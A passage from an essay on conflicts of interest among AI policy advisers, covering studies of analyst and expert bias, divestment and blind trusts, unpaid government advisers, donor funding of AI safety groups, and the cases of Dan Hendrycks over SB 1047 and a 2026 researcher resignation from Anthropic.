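This fits the lawsuit experiment by Babcock's team, in which people who learned their side only after reading the file were less biased than those who knew it from the start. But there are other possible explanations. The older analysts may have been reluctant to contradict their published recommendations, or may have liked the managers they had dealt with for years. The banks may also have begun hiring a different kind of person. An AI adviser who sells shares on the morning of a hearing could still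 be influenced by having studied the evidence while holding them, by reluctance to contradict past advice, and by personal ties to people at the company. Other things equal, a legislature that wants unbiased advice should prefer someone who never held the stake.

People can also still hope for future work after they sell a financial interest, and that hope can even become more important. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who forecast the profits of banks. Some of these banks had research departments and so might one day hire the analyst, while others had none. The same analysts made higher first forecasts of the year and lower last forecasts for possible employers than for the other banks, which made it easier for the possible employers to beat expectations when they announced their results.

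The pattern became stronger after the Global Settlement. Horton and colleagues link this to a shrinking job market. Banks had cut research spending by more than 40% from its 2000 level, the number of analysts had fallen by 15% to 20%, and pay had dropped by a third or more. Analysts whose last forecasts were more pessimistic about possible employers were also more likely to move to a more prestigious firm. Horton and colleagues excluded analysts at the top banks from the main group, so their findings don't contradict the fall in bias at the twelve settling banks. The findings do suggest that a reform aimed at one interest can strengthen another. A former AI employee who has sold every share may still want to return to the industry when the advisory job ends.

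Other holdings are easier to overlook. A spouse may own the same shares, which is why the original NIH rule covered immediate families. An adviser may also sell shares in an AI developer but keep shares in a chip maker whose sales depend on that developer.

### Blind trusts, gifts and delayed sales

Many people who say they have dealt with a shareholding have done something short of selling it. Suppose an adviser owns $1 million of shares in an AI developer, and a bill would raise the share price by 5%. The adviser's gain if the bill passes depends on the arrangement:

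| Arrangement | Adviser's gain if the bill passes |
|---|---|
| Keeps the shares | $50,000 |
| Puts them in a blind trust, which has not yet sold them | $50,000 |
| Promises to sell them after the vote | $50,000 |
| Gives 80% to a charity, which keeps them | $10,000, and $40,000 for the charity |
| Moves the money into a fund with 2% in the company | $1,000 |
| Sells them for cash | Nothing |

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and doesn't tell the owner what the trust buys or sells. This stops the owner from trading on confidential information. But the owner knows which assets went in, so US federal ethics rules treat those assets as a conflict until the trustee has sold them or they are worth less than $1,000. A trust is a poor remedy for shares in a private company, which the trustee may be unable to sell for years.

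Giving shares to charity removes the adviser's personal gain, and giving up the money can also be a sign of sincerity. If the charity keeps the shares and the adviser helps run it, the adviser still has some interest in their value through the charity. A promise to give the shares away later does less to remove the conflict, because the adviser can usually still decide when to give them, and sometimes whether to.

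A delayed sale can make an adviser care more about the short term. Employees of a newly listed company often have to wait about six months before they can sell their shares. An adviser who plans to sell gains from anything that keeps the price up until the sale, such as a postponed vote. A postponement may matter little to long-term holders.

A fund spreads the money over many companies, so no single one matters much. This works well for a bill that helps one developer at another's expense, but less well for a bill that affects all developers, since large technology companies make up much of a typical US share fund. Percentage limits can also mislead, since a researcher who cuts a stake to just under 5% of a $1 billion company still owns nearly $50 million of shares. Graham and colleagues note that research seldom separates conflicts by size or type, so there is little evidence for setting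 any such limit.

US executive branch officials who must sell assets to meet ethics rules can postpone the capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. Postponing the tax makes the sale a weaker signal of sincerity, because the official gives up less, but the sale still removes the same interest and may deter fewer experts from taking the job.

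## Unpaid roles and interests that are not financial

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's company xAI for a salary of one dollar. Such arrangements have a long history in the US government. An adviser on a token salary still keeps any shares and outside income, and may also be committed to a cause or feel loyal to whoever offered the post.

### The dollar-a-year men

During both world wars, the US government recruited business executives to run parts of the war economy for a dollar a year. According to Brookings (2002), they kept their positions and salaries at the companies they headed. Those companies could gain or lose a great deal from the executives' decisions in government.

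Some people who took government roles gave up more than others. In 1940 Time reported that Edward Stettinius had left a $100,000 job as chairman of US Steel to oversee raw materials for President Roosevelt's defence commission. Stettinius's senior assistant, Charles Adams, was chairman of two companies, Air Reduction and U.S. Industrial Alcohol.

Critics complained more about delay than about theft. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in 1942 The Nation warned of the consequences of leaving industrial mobilization to businessmen, and that an editorial accused steel makers of resisting higher production because it threatened stable prices. That spring Robert Guthrie resigned from the War Production Board, saying that its dollar-a-year men were causing delays, and a Senate committee led by Harry Truman took up the criticism. Time's *The Pain and the Necessity* quotes The Economist's explanation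 of the same problem in Britain, which was that someone who has spent a lifetime in a trade will "see the pain more clearly than the necessity" of disrupting it. Such a person can be entirely honest. For example, a steel executive who remembers prices collapsing after the last boom may sincerely believe that new mills are a mistake.

The Smithsonian article concludes that the businessmen proved their worth, because American factories outproduced the enemy. Their record shows that they were capable, but it can't show whether production would have grown faster under equally capable officials who had no company to protect.

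The government also set rules to limit conflicts of interest. A 1917 law banned anyone from supplementing the salaries of federal employees, and in 1919 Congress barred the War Department's purchasing officials from private business dealings with the government for two years after they left. In the Second World War, the dollar-a-year men had to disclose their holdings and undergo background checks, according to Lake Tahoe News (2017).

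### The 1955 inquiry into officials without pay

The practice continued after the war. In 1950 President Truman issued *Executive Order 10182* (Truman Library), which let agencies appoint experts "without compensation" and exempted them from several conflict-of-interest laws. Officials now called these appointees WOCs.

In July and August 1955, a House subcommittee held hearings on possible conflicts of interest among unpaid government officials. The record, the House Judiciary Committee's *WOC's and Government Advisory Groups* (1955), deals mainly with the Business and Defense Services Administration, a part of the Commerce Department that worked closely with industry. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Interim Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1956), the subcommittee's main complaint was that senior officials often simply approved decisions that businesses had already made.

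Congress changed the rules before that report appeared. Four days after the last hearing, it enacted U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1955* (1955), which set these conditions for unpaid appointees:

- They could advise on policy, but only full-time salaried officials could decide it.
- Before appointing one, an agency had to certify that it could not find a qualified person willing to do the job full-time for a salary.
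- They could not negotiate government contracts with their own employer or with any firm in which they had a financial interest. They also could not act on those firms' applications for government help.
- They had to publish the names of companies in which they held a financial interest, or had held one in the previous 60 days, and report changes every six months.

Congress accepted the most obvious conflict of interest when it let an appointee's private employer keep paying a salary under the act. It required disclosure and restricted what the appointee could do, which was a partial form of recusal. These rules would have been unnecessary if unpaid officials had no conflicts.

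President Eisenhower's order carrying out the act, *Executive Order 10647* (National Archives, 1955), required appointees to list companies that owed them bonuses, share options, severance pay or retirement benefits, even if those interests were still contingent. Under that rule, an employee of an AI developer would have to declare unvested equity. But the lists gave only the companies' names, so a reader could not tell a $500 holding from a $5 million one.

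PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4560* shows that US law still allows the appointment of unpaid experts. Amendment notes reproduced by Counsel Stack indicate that Congress has replaced the 1955 rule on publishing these experts' holdings.

An unpaid post also favours people who can afford to take it. A university researcher may need a salary to spend six months working on a bill, while an executive whose company keeps paying them, or someone already rich from AI shares, does not. Giving up the salary may also cost a large shareholder little, since a 3% rise in the value of $5 million of shares makes up for $150,000 in lost pay.

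### Gifts and being hired by one side

People can favour someone who has treated them well even when they expect nothing more. In *You Owe Me* (2017), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt had subjects choose between two sellers' products on behalf of a client. One seller, picked at random, could give the chooser a small gift. The gift carried no information about the product, and choosers had nothing further to gain by favouring the giver. They still favoured the giver, most strongly when someone else bore the cost.

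The choosers knew the gift was meant to influence them. Neither disclosing the gift nor limiting its size effectively reduced its influence. Choosers also turned against a seller who could have given a gift but did not, so a company may lose influence by withholding gifts where they are customary.

University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) notes a similar pattern among health professionals who accept small gifts from industry, but companies may give more to people who already like their products. Malmendier and Schmidt ruled out that explanation for their own results by choosing the giver at random. An AI company could offer an unpaid adviser early access to a model, free computing time or a trip to a conference. The legislature would be in a position like the client's, since any favour the adviser returned would harm the public.

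Being hired by one side can have a similar effect. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as more dangerous.

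At its largest, the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average expert on the prosecution side gave a higher score than about 80% of those on the defence side. The gap was generally larger on a test of psychopathy, which requires the expert to judge someone's character, than on one that mostly counts facts such as previous convictions.

Both sides' experts were paid, so payment alone can't explain why their scores differed. Some may have hoped for more work from the same side, and others may have begun to see themselves as part of a team. The lawyers couldn't have picked experts who already agreed with them, as they could in a real trial, because the researchers assigned the sides.

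An adviser who works unpaid for a company or a campaign group has also taken a side. If taking a side biases unpaid advisers too, the bias should be weaker when they count how many companies published a safety plan than when they judge whether the plans are adequate. A legislature could avoid some of this bias by appointing the expert itself, so that the expert works for neither industry nor its critics.

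### Should careers, specialties and causes count?

Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine*, sort interests other than money into four overlapping types. AI policy has close equivalents of each:

| Type of interest | Example from medicine | Possible equivalent in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Surgeons and physiotherapists disagree about whether to operate on arthritic knees | A specialist in testing models recommends mandatory tests |
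| Intellectual | A researcher assesses evidence about their own theory | A researcher known for predicting a danger judges whether it has appeared |
| Ideological | A campaigner against vaccines reviews research on their harms | A committed believer in free markets, or in slowing AI down, advises on a licensing bill |
| Personal | A reviewer assesses a close collaborator's paper | An adviser assesses a company run by friends |

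People who want such interests declared argue that they can influence people as strongly as money. One example in the 2026 review is William McBride, the Australian obstetrician who discovered that thalidomide damaged unborn babies. McBride later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, also caused birth defects, falsified data to prove it, and lost his medical licence. He had been right about one hidden danger and was too sure that he had found another. An AI researcher whose early warnings came true could also become too sure of a later one, even without falsifying anything.

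Several studies collected by Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues suggest that less extreme commitments matter too. One examined 143 papers on breast cancer screening, which sometimes leads to treatment of tumours that would never have caused harm. Authors who worked in screening downplayed or rejected this problem in 40% of their papers, compared with 7% for authors with no connection to screening. Another study compared pooled analyses of homeopathy trials. The 13 analyses whose authors had a homeopathy-related conflict found a clear benefit (odds ratio 0.60, where values below 1 favour homeopathy), while the 7 without such a conflict found none (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.23).

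These comparisons have the same weakness as the FDA voting studies. People who believe in screening may choose to work in it, and they also earn a living from it, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a specialty or a belief. An experiment provides better evidence. Psychologists reviewed invented research and rated it lower when the results contradicted their own theories. In a study of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts, reviewers gave more favourable scores when their research networks were close to the authors'. Close collaborators may do better work, or reviewers may find familiar methods more convincing.

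Few researchers declare non-financial interests. One study of 200 clinical trials found that 57% disclosed financial interests and 4% disclosed other kinds. The form most medical journals use has twelve items about money and one item, without examples, for everything else. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2018) say in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* that biomedicine often overlooks such interests, partly because they are so varied and evidence about their effects is limited.

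*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), by Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, responds to demands for wider disclosure. It argues that all researchers have interests, and that calling every interest a conflict blurs a clear category and distracts from financial conflicts, which have the best evidence of harm. A surgeon can sell shares in a company that makes artificial hips, or skip a meeting about its products, but can't set aside the training that helps make the surgeon's advice worth having. Recusal over training would therefore mean excluding the surgeon altogether, and a panel that excluded everyone with strong convictions or relevant experience would have few useful members.

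The legal scholar Marc Rodwin accepts that intellectual commitments can bias people, but argues that if every source of bias counts as a conflict of interest, the term just means bias.

The dispute has continued without much new evidence. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) still found publications on the subject comparatively rare. Of 190 articles published on it between 1970 and 2023, 55% argued that institutions should manage non-financial conflicts and 11% argued that they need not. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues take a middle position. They place interests on a spectrum from purely financial ones to religious belief, with careers somewhere between, and think the main task is deciding when an interest is strong enough to count.

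Bero and Grundy argue persuasively that beliefs should not count as conflicts of interest. Legislatures ask AI experts what they believe about the dangers, so treating those beliefs as conflicts would disqualify anyone who had reached a conclusion. Their argument is weaker for careers. A researcher may have built a reputation on a prediction, or may run an institute that would lose its purpose if the prediction failed. Changing their mind would hurt their career whether or not the new view was correct, even if no money were involved.

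Some critics also argue that financial interests are worse because they all favour the sponsor, while personal biases point in different directions and tend to cancel out. This is more plausible for a large and varied profession than for a small panel. If a committee hears four AI researchers who trained together, admire the same authors and depend on the same donors, they will probably err in the same direction, and adding a fifth from the same circle would not correct their errors.

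Institutions can limit or balance people's roles instead of excluding them. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, doesn't let review authors decide whether to include a study they helped write or grade its quality, but they can do other work on the review. Journals can invite a second reviewer who holds a different theory. A committee that has asked an audit specialist whether audits work could also ask someone whose career doesn't depend on audits.

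Disclosing beliefs also has drawbacks. Van Beersel Krejcikova and colleagues warn that requiring people to disclose sensitive matters can lead them to stay silent or refuse to take part. They describe a debate about male circumcision in a Danish medical journal, in which someone suggested that authors state their position on the practice but not their religion. An adviser on AI could likewise say "I have campaigned for a licensing law since 2023" without describing their whole philosophy, and a legislator would probably find that more useful.

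### Donors who own AI shares

Many AI safety groups are charities with no product to sell. But if a grant pays most of an adviser's wages, the adviser has a financial interest in pleasing the donor, even if both say they are motivated by a cause. Patient groups funded by drug companies may have the same interest in pleasing their donors.

A donor's own investments can complicate these interests further. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the largest supporters of AI safety work. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He later moved Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle.

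Someone who donates shares to a charity gives up the personal profit, but the budgets of the groups the charity funds can still depend on the share price. If a charity keeps a $500 million stake and a new law raises the share price by 1%, it has $5 million more to give away, possibly to the groups that lobbied for the law. To break this connection, the charity would have to sell the shares and invest the money in something unrelated to AI.

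Employees who give their shares to AI safety charities would create the same connection. A group could receive money from hundreds of one company's employees, with no dominant donor, and still depend heavily on that company.

It is hard to tell whether such funding changes what groups say, because donors look for people who already agree with them, as drug companies do when they choose advisers. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and also led Anthropic's 2021 investment round. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The request seemed to go against Tallinn's investment, because it applied to Anthropic too, but a pause could also have helped any company that was behind OpenAI at the time. The letter is therefore compatible with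 a sincere fear of AI, a commercial motive or both.

Cases where the donor's interest clearly conflicts with the group's stated principles would be more informative. If a group that favours independent audits criticizes a company in its donor's portfolio for refusing one, its other advice becomes more credible. A legislator has a specific reason to discount the group's advice if it repeatedly makes an exception for that company.

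A rule that required advisers to disclose only their own shares would not reveal any of this. An employee of a safety group could truthfully declare no shares while working for an organisation that depends on the proceeds of one company's stock. To judge the advice, a legislator would need to know who the group's largest donors are, roughly how much of its budget each provides, and whether they hold AI shares.

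### Attacks on effective altruism

Critics often skip these details and object to a group's philosophy instead. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that several US officials attacked the movement within weeks of each other. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology dangerous.

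Many people in the movement work on AI safety because they believe advanced AI could destroy humanity, and they often know and fund one another. A legislator who hears the same warning from five groups should want to know whether they share a donor or a set of assumptions, because if they do, the five warnings may be little stronger as evidence than one.

But membership is a weaker guide to what a person will advise than the officials implied. According to Forlini, adherents have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they expect AI to bring great benefits as well as great dangers. One member may therefore help a company build a more powerful model while another campaigns to stop it. The officials also serve an administration that worries that slowing AI down would help China and hurt a stock market that AI companies have lifted. By the officials' own reasoning, those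 interests would be grounds to discount their criticism too.

The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appears to have grown since the campaign began. But the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were issuing prominent warnings at the same time, so this doesn't show that the attacks backfired.

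Attacking people for their beliefs could also make disclosure less honest. If an adviser expects officials to treat any link with effective altruism as disloyalty, it is safest for the adviser not to mention it. Hiding this philosophical label also means the legislator learns less about shared funding, which matters much more.

### Does open advocacy cost scientists credibility?

Scientists who want to influence policy often worry that people will stop believing them if they recommend a law. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a recommendation of a particular policy.

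The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions, including the one in which he called for a specific regulation, limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the versions significantly changed people's trust in climate scientists in general.

People therefore don't seem to punish advocacy itself. They may have reacted to the nuclear proposal because they disliked nuclear power or because they didn't expect a climate scientist to make it, and the experiment can't separate these reasons. An AI researcher may likewise lose credibility for recommending an unpopular rule but not for recommending a popular one on equally good evidence, which would mean that listeners judge the researcher partly by whether they like the proposal.

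The results may not carry over fully to a legislature. Participants read a single unchallenged statement, whereas a witness at a hearing faces opponents who can point to donors, old speeches and friends in the industry. The researchers also measured how credible the scientist seemed, not whether people could tell good advice from bad.

Legislators can better judge how much to trust a witness who advocates openly than one with the same convictions who presents themselves as a neutral expert. If a witness has campaigned for strict testing rules for five years, legislators can tell which way any bias probably runs, which a disclosure of AI shares often does not show. They can then ask what evidence would change the witness's mind and invite someone who opposes the rules to reply.

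## What happened when AI advisers disclosed or divested

Dan Hendrycks gave up a stake in a safety company in 2024, and Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares in Anthropic in 2026. Both were calling for stronger action on AI safety at the time, and critics of both continued to object, mostly on grounds other than those holdings. Officials in Washington and London have relied on sales, recusals and waivers. Some policy papers and articles have included disclosures of their writers' interests, and others have omitted them.

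### Dan Hendrycks and California's SB 1047

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI and informs policymakers about them. In 2023 he also became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Time reported that year that he held no equity and took a $1 salary to avoid conflicts of interest. The CAIS newsletter had recently warned that a new Musk company would increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks said he still believed this, but expected xAI to become a leading company and preferred to help make its systems safe.

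In mid-2023 a California state senator, Scott Wiener, announced plans for a bill on AI safety and approached CAIS for help. CAIS set up a lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, which became one of three co-sponsors of the bill, SB 1047. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. The bill required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and undergo outside audits.

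Accounts differ on how much of the bill the fund wrote. The technology news site Pirate Wires claimed the fund effectively wrote it. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said in May 2024 that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Hendrycks testified for the bill on July 2, 2024.

Later that month, Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks co-founded, announced its public launch with two products for making AI models safer. Pirate Wires accused him of a conflict of interest, arguing that he could profit from a market his own group's bill would create, and that his company could gain power over the industry if its tests became the standard for deciding which models were safe.

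Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accountancy firm's, which check whether a company did what it said it did, not whether its safety tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan had no plans to offer audits under the bill and that he, as an adviser, was not involved in any such work. Pirate Wires pointed out that Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". It also argued that an auditor would need data from tools like Gray Swan's, so the company could profit without auditing anyone.

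The critics had the stronger case here, because a law that makes developers show that they tested their models will increase demand for tests, whoever does the audit. The charge about power was weaker. Pirate Wires first reported that a new state agency would choose the auditors, which would have made closeness to regulators valuable, but it later corrected this because the bill merely allowed third parties to do the audits.

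On July 25 the company said in a statement that it had no position on SB 1047, would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements and would never become a compliance auditor (Gray Swan, 2024). It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

### What the divestment changed

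Hendrycks no longer stood to make money if Gray Swan profited from the bill. That answered the first charge more reliably than the company's promises about its products, which no outsider could enforce.

The divestment did little to answer the second charge, which was about influence, because Hendrycks still advised the company and led the group behind the bill. The group also had a large donor with its own interests. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given it around $10 million, according to Pirate Wires, and one of the funder's two main backers had invested in Anthropic.

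The timing also limited what the divestment could achieve. Hendrycks had already testified, and his group had helped draft the bill while Gray Swan was developing its products in private. If the stake had influenced anyone's view of what the audit clauses should require, selling it in late July did not change those clauses. Disclosure would have been most useful during the drafting, when Wiener's staff could have asked someone with no stake in a testing company to review the clauses.

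Hendrycks's divestment is hard to judge as evidence of sincerity because Gray Swan did not publish the value of his stake. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, first said Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity. After readers questioned this, the blog added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that Hendrycks says he turned down $20 million of equity in xAI.

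If the figure is right, declining $20 million is stronger evidence about Hendrycks's motives than giving up a small stake, but it involved a different company. It suggests that money is not his main motive, which is relevant to all his advice. It doesn't show what he would have recommended on audits if he had never helped found a testing company.

### Whether Hendrycks's critics relented

Astral Codex Ten reports that Hendrycks had gained a reputation for being incorruptible, and blames the accusation on "trolls". But the blog's author already supported him, so this is poor evidence that the divestment won anyone over.

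The accusation against Hendrycks persisted after he gave up his stake. In November 2024, four months after he had promised to divest, a business magazine still mentioned the shares when introducing him. The article, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024), covered his next advisory post and reported both the accusation and the divestment.

Opponents of the bill also complained more broadly that SB 1047 was a plot by big AI companies to burden smaller rivals. Astral Codex Ten notes that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill, which should have counted against this theory, but doubts that any opponent changed their mind. xAI supported the bill, and according to the blog, Anthropic came round to it after the sponsors had taken its feedback into account. If opponents still believed the theory after three of the supposed beneficiaries opposed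 the bill, one person's divestment was unlikely to persuade them.

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Neither result is strong evidence about the divestment's effect. Legislators may have voted for the bill without having heard of Gray Swan, and Newsom's stated reason was unrelated to the divestment.

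Goldman was reporting on Hendrycks's post at Scale AI, a company then worth $14 billion that labels data for training AI models. Hendrycks said that the post paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI, and that he took no equity in any of his advisory roles. He and Scale were already working together on research and model evaluation. Goldman suggested that Scale also gained someone with connections across the industry and to Musk, who was close to the incoming Trump administration. A company can therefore benefit from an adviser's contacts and reputation even if it pays him almost nothing. A legislator who hears about the $12 salary learns that Hendrycks has little to gain financially, but not what Scale hopes to gain.

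### How much the bill was worth to shareholders

The veto also offers a rough way to measure how serious a conflict of interest over SB 1047 was. Astral Codex Ten reports that prediction markets, where people bet on events, gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before the veto. If investors agreed, the veto should have raised AI companies' share prices by about a third of the loss investors expected from the law. If they expected the law to cut a company's value by 6%, for example, its shares should have risen by about 2%.

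The blog looked at Nvidia, the chip maker TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft. Their shares rose by about 0.5% on average, and so did the Nasdaq index. Share prices move daily for many reasons, so this can't rule out a cost of 1% or 2%, but it makes a very large one unlikely. The author used the result to argue that the bill would not have harmed the industry. The result also suggests that owning shares in these companies gave an adviser only a small financial interest in the bill.

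A testing start-up is different because a new law could create much of its market. Suppose SB 1047 would have cut Microsoft's value by 0.5% and raised a small testing company's by 50%. If the bill had become law, an adviser with $1 million of Microsoft shares would have lost $5,000, while one with $100,000 of shares in the testing company would have gained $50,000, so the smaller holding would have been the more serious conflict. The four companies also earn most of their money outside the business the bill would have regulated, so the comparison is weak evidence about shares in a company such as xAI or Anthropic, which had no public share price at the time.

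### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

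Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

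The next evening, the news site Axios published an interview in *Scoop* with Coxon about his shares (Mills, 2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he said employees' stock vested only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

### What Coxon gave up and what he kept

Coxon claimed only that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, which seems to be right. His OpenAI shares still gave him a financial interest in the subject, though it is hard to say which outcome would benefit him. He would probably lose money if Congress slowed down every leading developer, but he might gain if his warning hurt Anthropic and sent its customers to OpenAI, or if new rules kept smaller competitors out.

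Suppose, for illustration, that Coxon's OpenAI shares were worth $1 million. A law that cut the company's value by 10% would cost him $100,000, while a 2% rise in its value at Anthropic's expense would earn him $20,000. He criticized both companies and wanted both to slow down, so on these numbers his warning went against his remaining interest. Someone who thinks regulation mainly protects the largest developers would choose different numbers and might reach the opposite conclusion.

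It is also difficult to say how much Coxon sacrificed. Anyone who leaves a job early gives up unvested shares. He lost the whole grant compared with staying for years, but only the part that would have vested in the next two months compared with waiting that long. The second comparison is the better test of sincerity, because someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have collected those shares and then resigned. Mills makes a similar point about researchers who had left other companies, particularly Google, over safety. They left after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested.

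The resignation is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said. It doesn't show how much he knew, and some of the coverage made that harder to judge. Fortune's headline referred to what he "saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but he spent most of those years at OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later.

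### Corroboration from colleagues who stayed

The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make an AI far more capable than people reliably do what people intend. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

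Hubinger and Marks, unlike Coxon, still worked for Anthropic and probably owned some of it. A legislator who ranked the three only by financial interest would trust Coxon most. But the claim Hubinger and Marks confirmed was mainly about what people who build AI believe. Current employees are the best witnesses available on that question, so Coxon's sacrifice added little to that part of the case.

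Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is also hard to explain as advertising. A company preparing to sell shares might want people to think its product is powerful, but it has less reason to want a senior scientist to say that the company does not know how to control the next version. Those who see such warnings as a push for regulation could still explain the remark that way.

The three statements are weaker evidence about the danger itself than three independent opinions would be, because the men worked at the same company and drew on much of the same research.

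### The objections to Coxon

The first objections came within two days. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Musk called the affair a "psy op" whose groundwork took a long time to prepare. Musk owns a competing AI company, so he had a conflict of interest too.

Musk was responding to Parker Thayer, a researcher who thought Coxon's thread was the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer found that people who fear extinction from AI had spread the post in its first minutes, when X's algorithm gives attention the most weight. He argued that these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. He pointed to two funders backed by Anthropic investors: Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets part of its money from Jaan Tallinn.

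The shared donors are relevant, but they don't show that anyone organized the post, because people who fear extinction from AI would have shared it eagerly even without a common funder. Thayer also found it suspicious that Coxon spoke up so close to the release of a radical AI bill. The timing could suggest planning, but several AI bills were in preparation in 2026, so almost any date would have been close to one.

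On September 15, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a different objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), arguing that Coxon was worried about AI long before he worked on it. In 2021 Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received money from funds linked to effective altruism. In 2022, according to a research group that read the filings, he received a $20,159 scholarship from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, though Goertzel describes that exact figure as "online gossip". Goertzel also accepts that Coxon is a capable researcher whose fears seem heartfelt. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, so he has a stake in how people see such work.

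If Goertzel is right about the history, it affects how much a legislator should learn from the resignation, even if Coxon was completely honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher who arrives with no particular worries has a 6% chance of resigning in alarm if the labs are reckless and a 1% chance if they are not. The resignation is six times as likely if the labs are reckless, so it is strong evidence that they are. Now suppose that a researcher who arrives already worried has a 30% chance of resigning if the labs are reckless and a 20% chance if they are not. That resignation is only one and a half times as likely if the labs are reckless, so it is weaker evidence. This is why earlier commitments matter and why giving up shares cannot make up for them.

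Goertzel also mentions that Coxon told Time he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI. A career in warning the public depends on people continuing to take the warnings seriously, so Coxon may have exchanged one kind of interest for another.

On September 24, the site that had accused Hendrycks also alleged that a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduces the claim, which rests on unnamed sources. Coxon had reportedly said that he was not working with any third party. If the claim is true, that statement would damage his credibility more than having a publicist would, since someone whose post has reached 100 million people might reasonably want help with interview requests.

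These critics objected to Coxon's donors, friends, earlier beliefs and publicity. None of them argued that he was still trying to profit from Anthropic shares. Giving up the shares may have removed that objection, or the critics may never have cared much about it. Some had made up their minds before Axios reported on the shares, almost a day after people started arguing about the post.

### The response in Congress

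Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress calling for urgent action within three days, most of them Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session.

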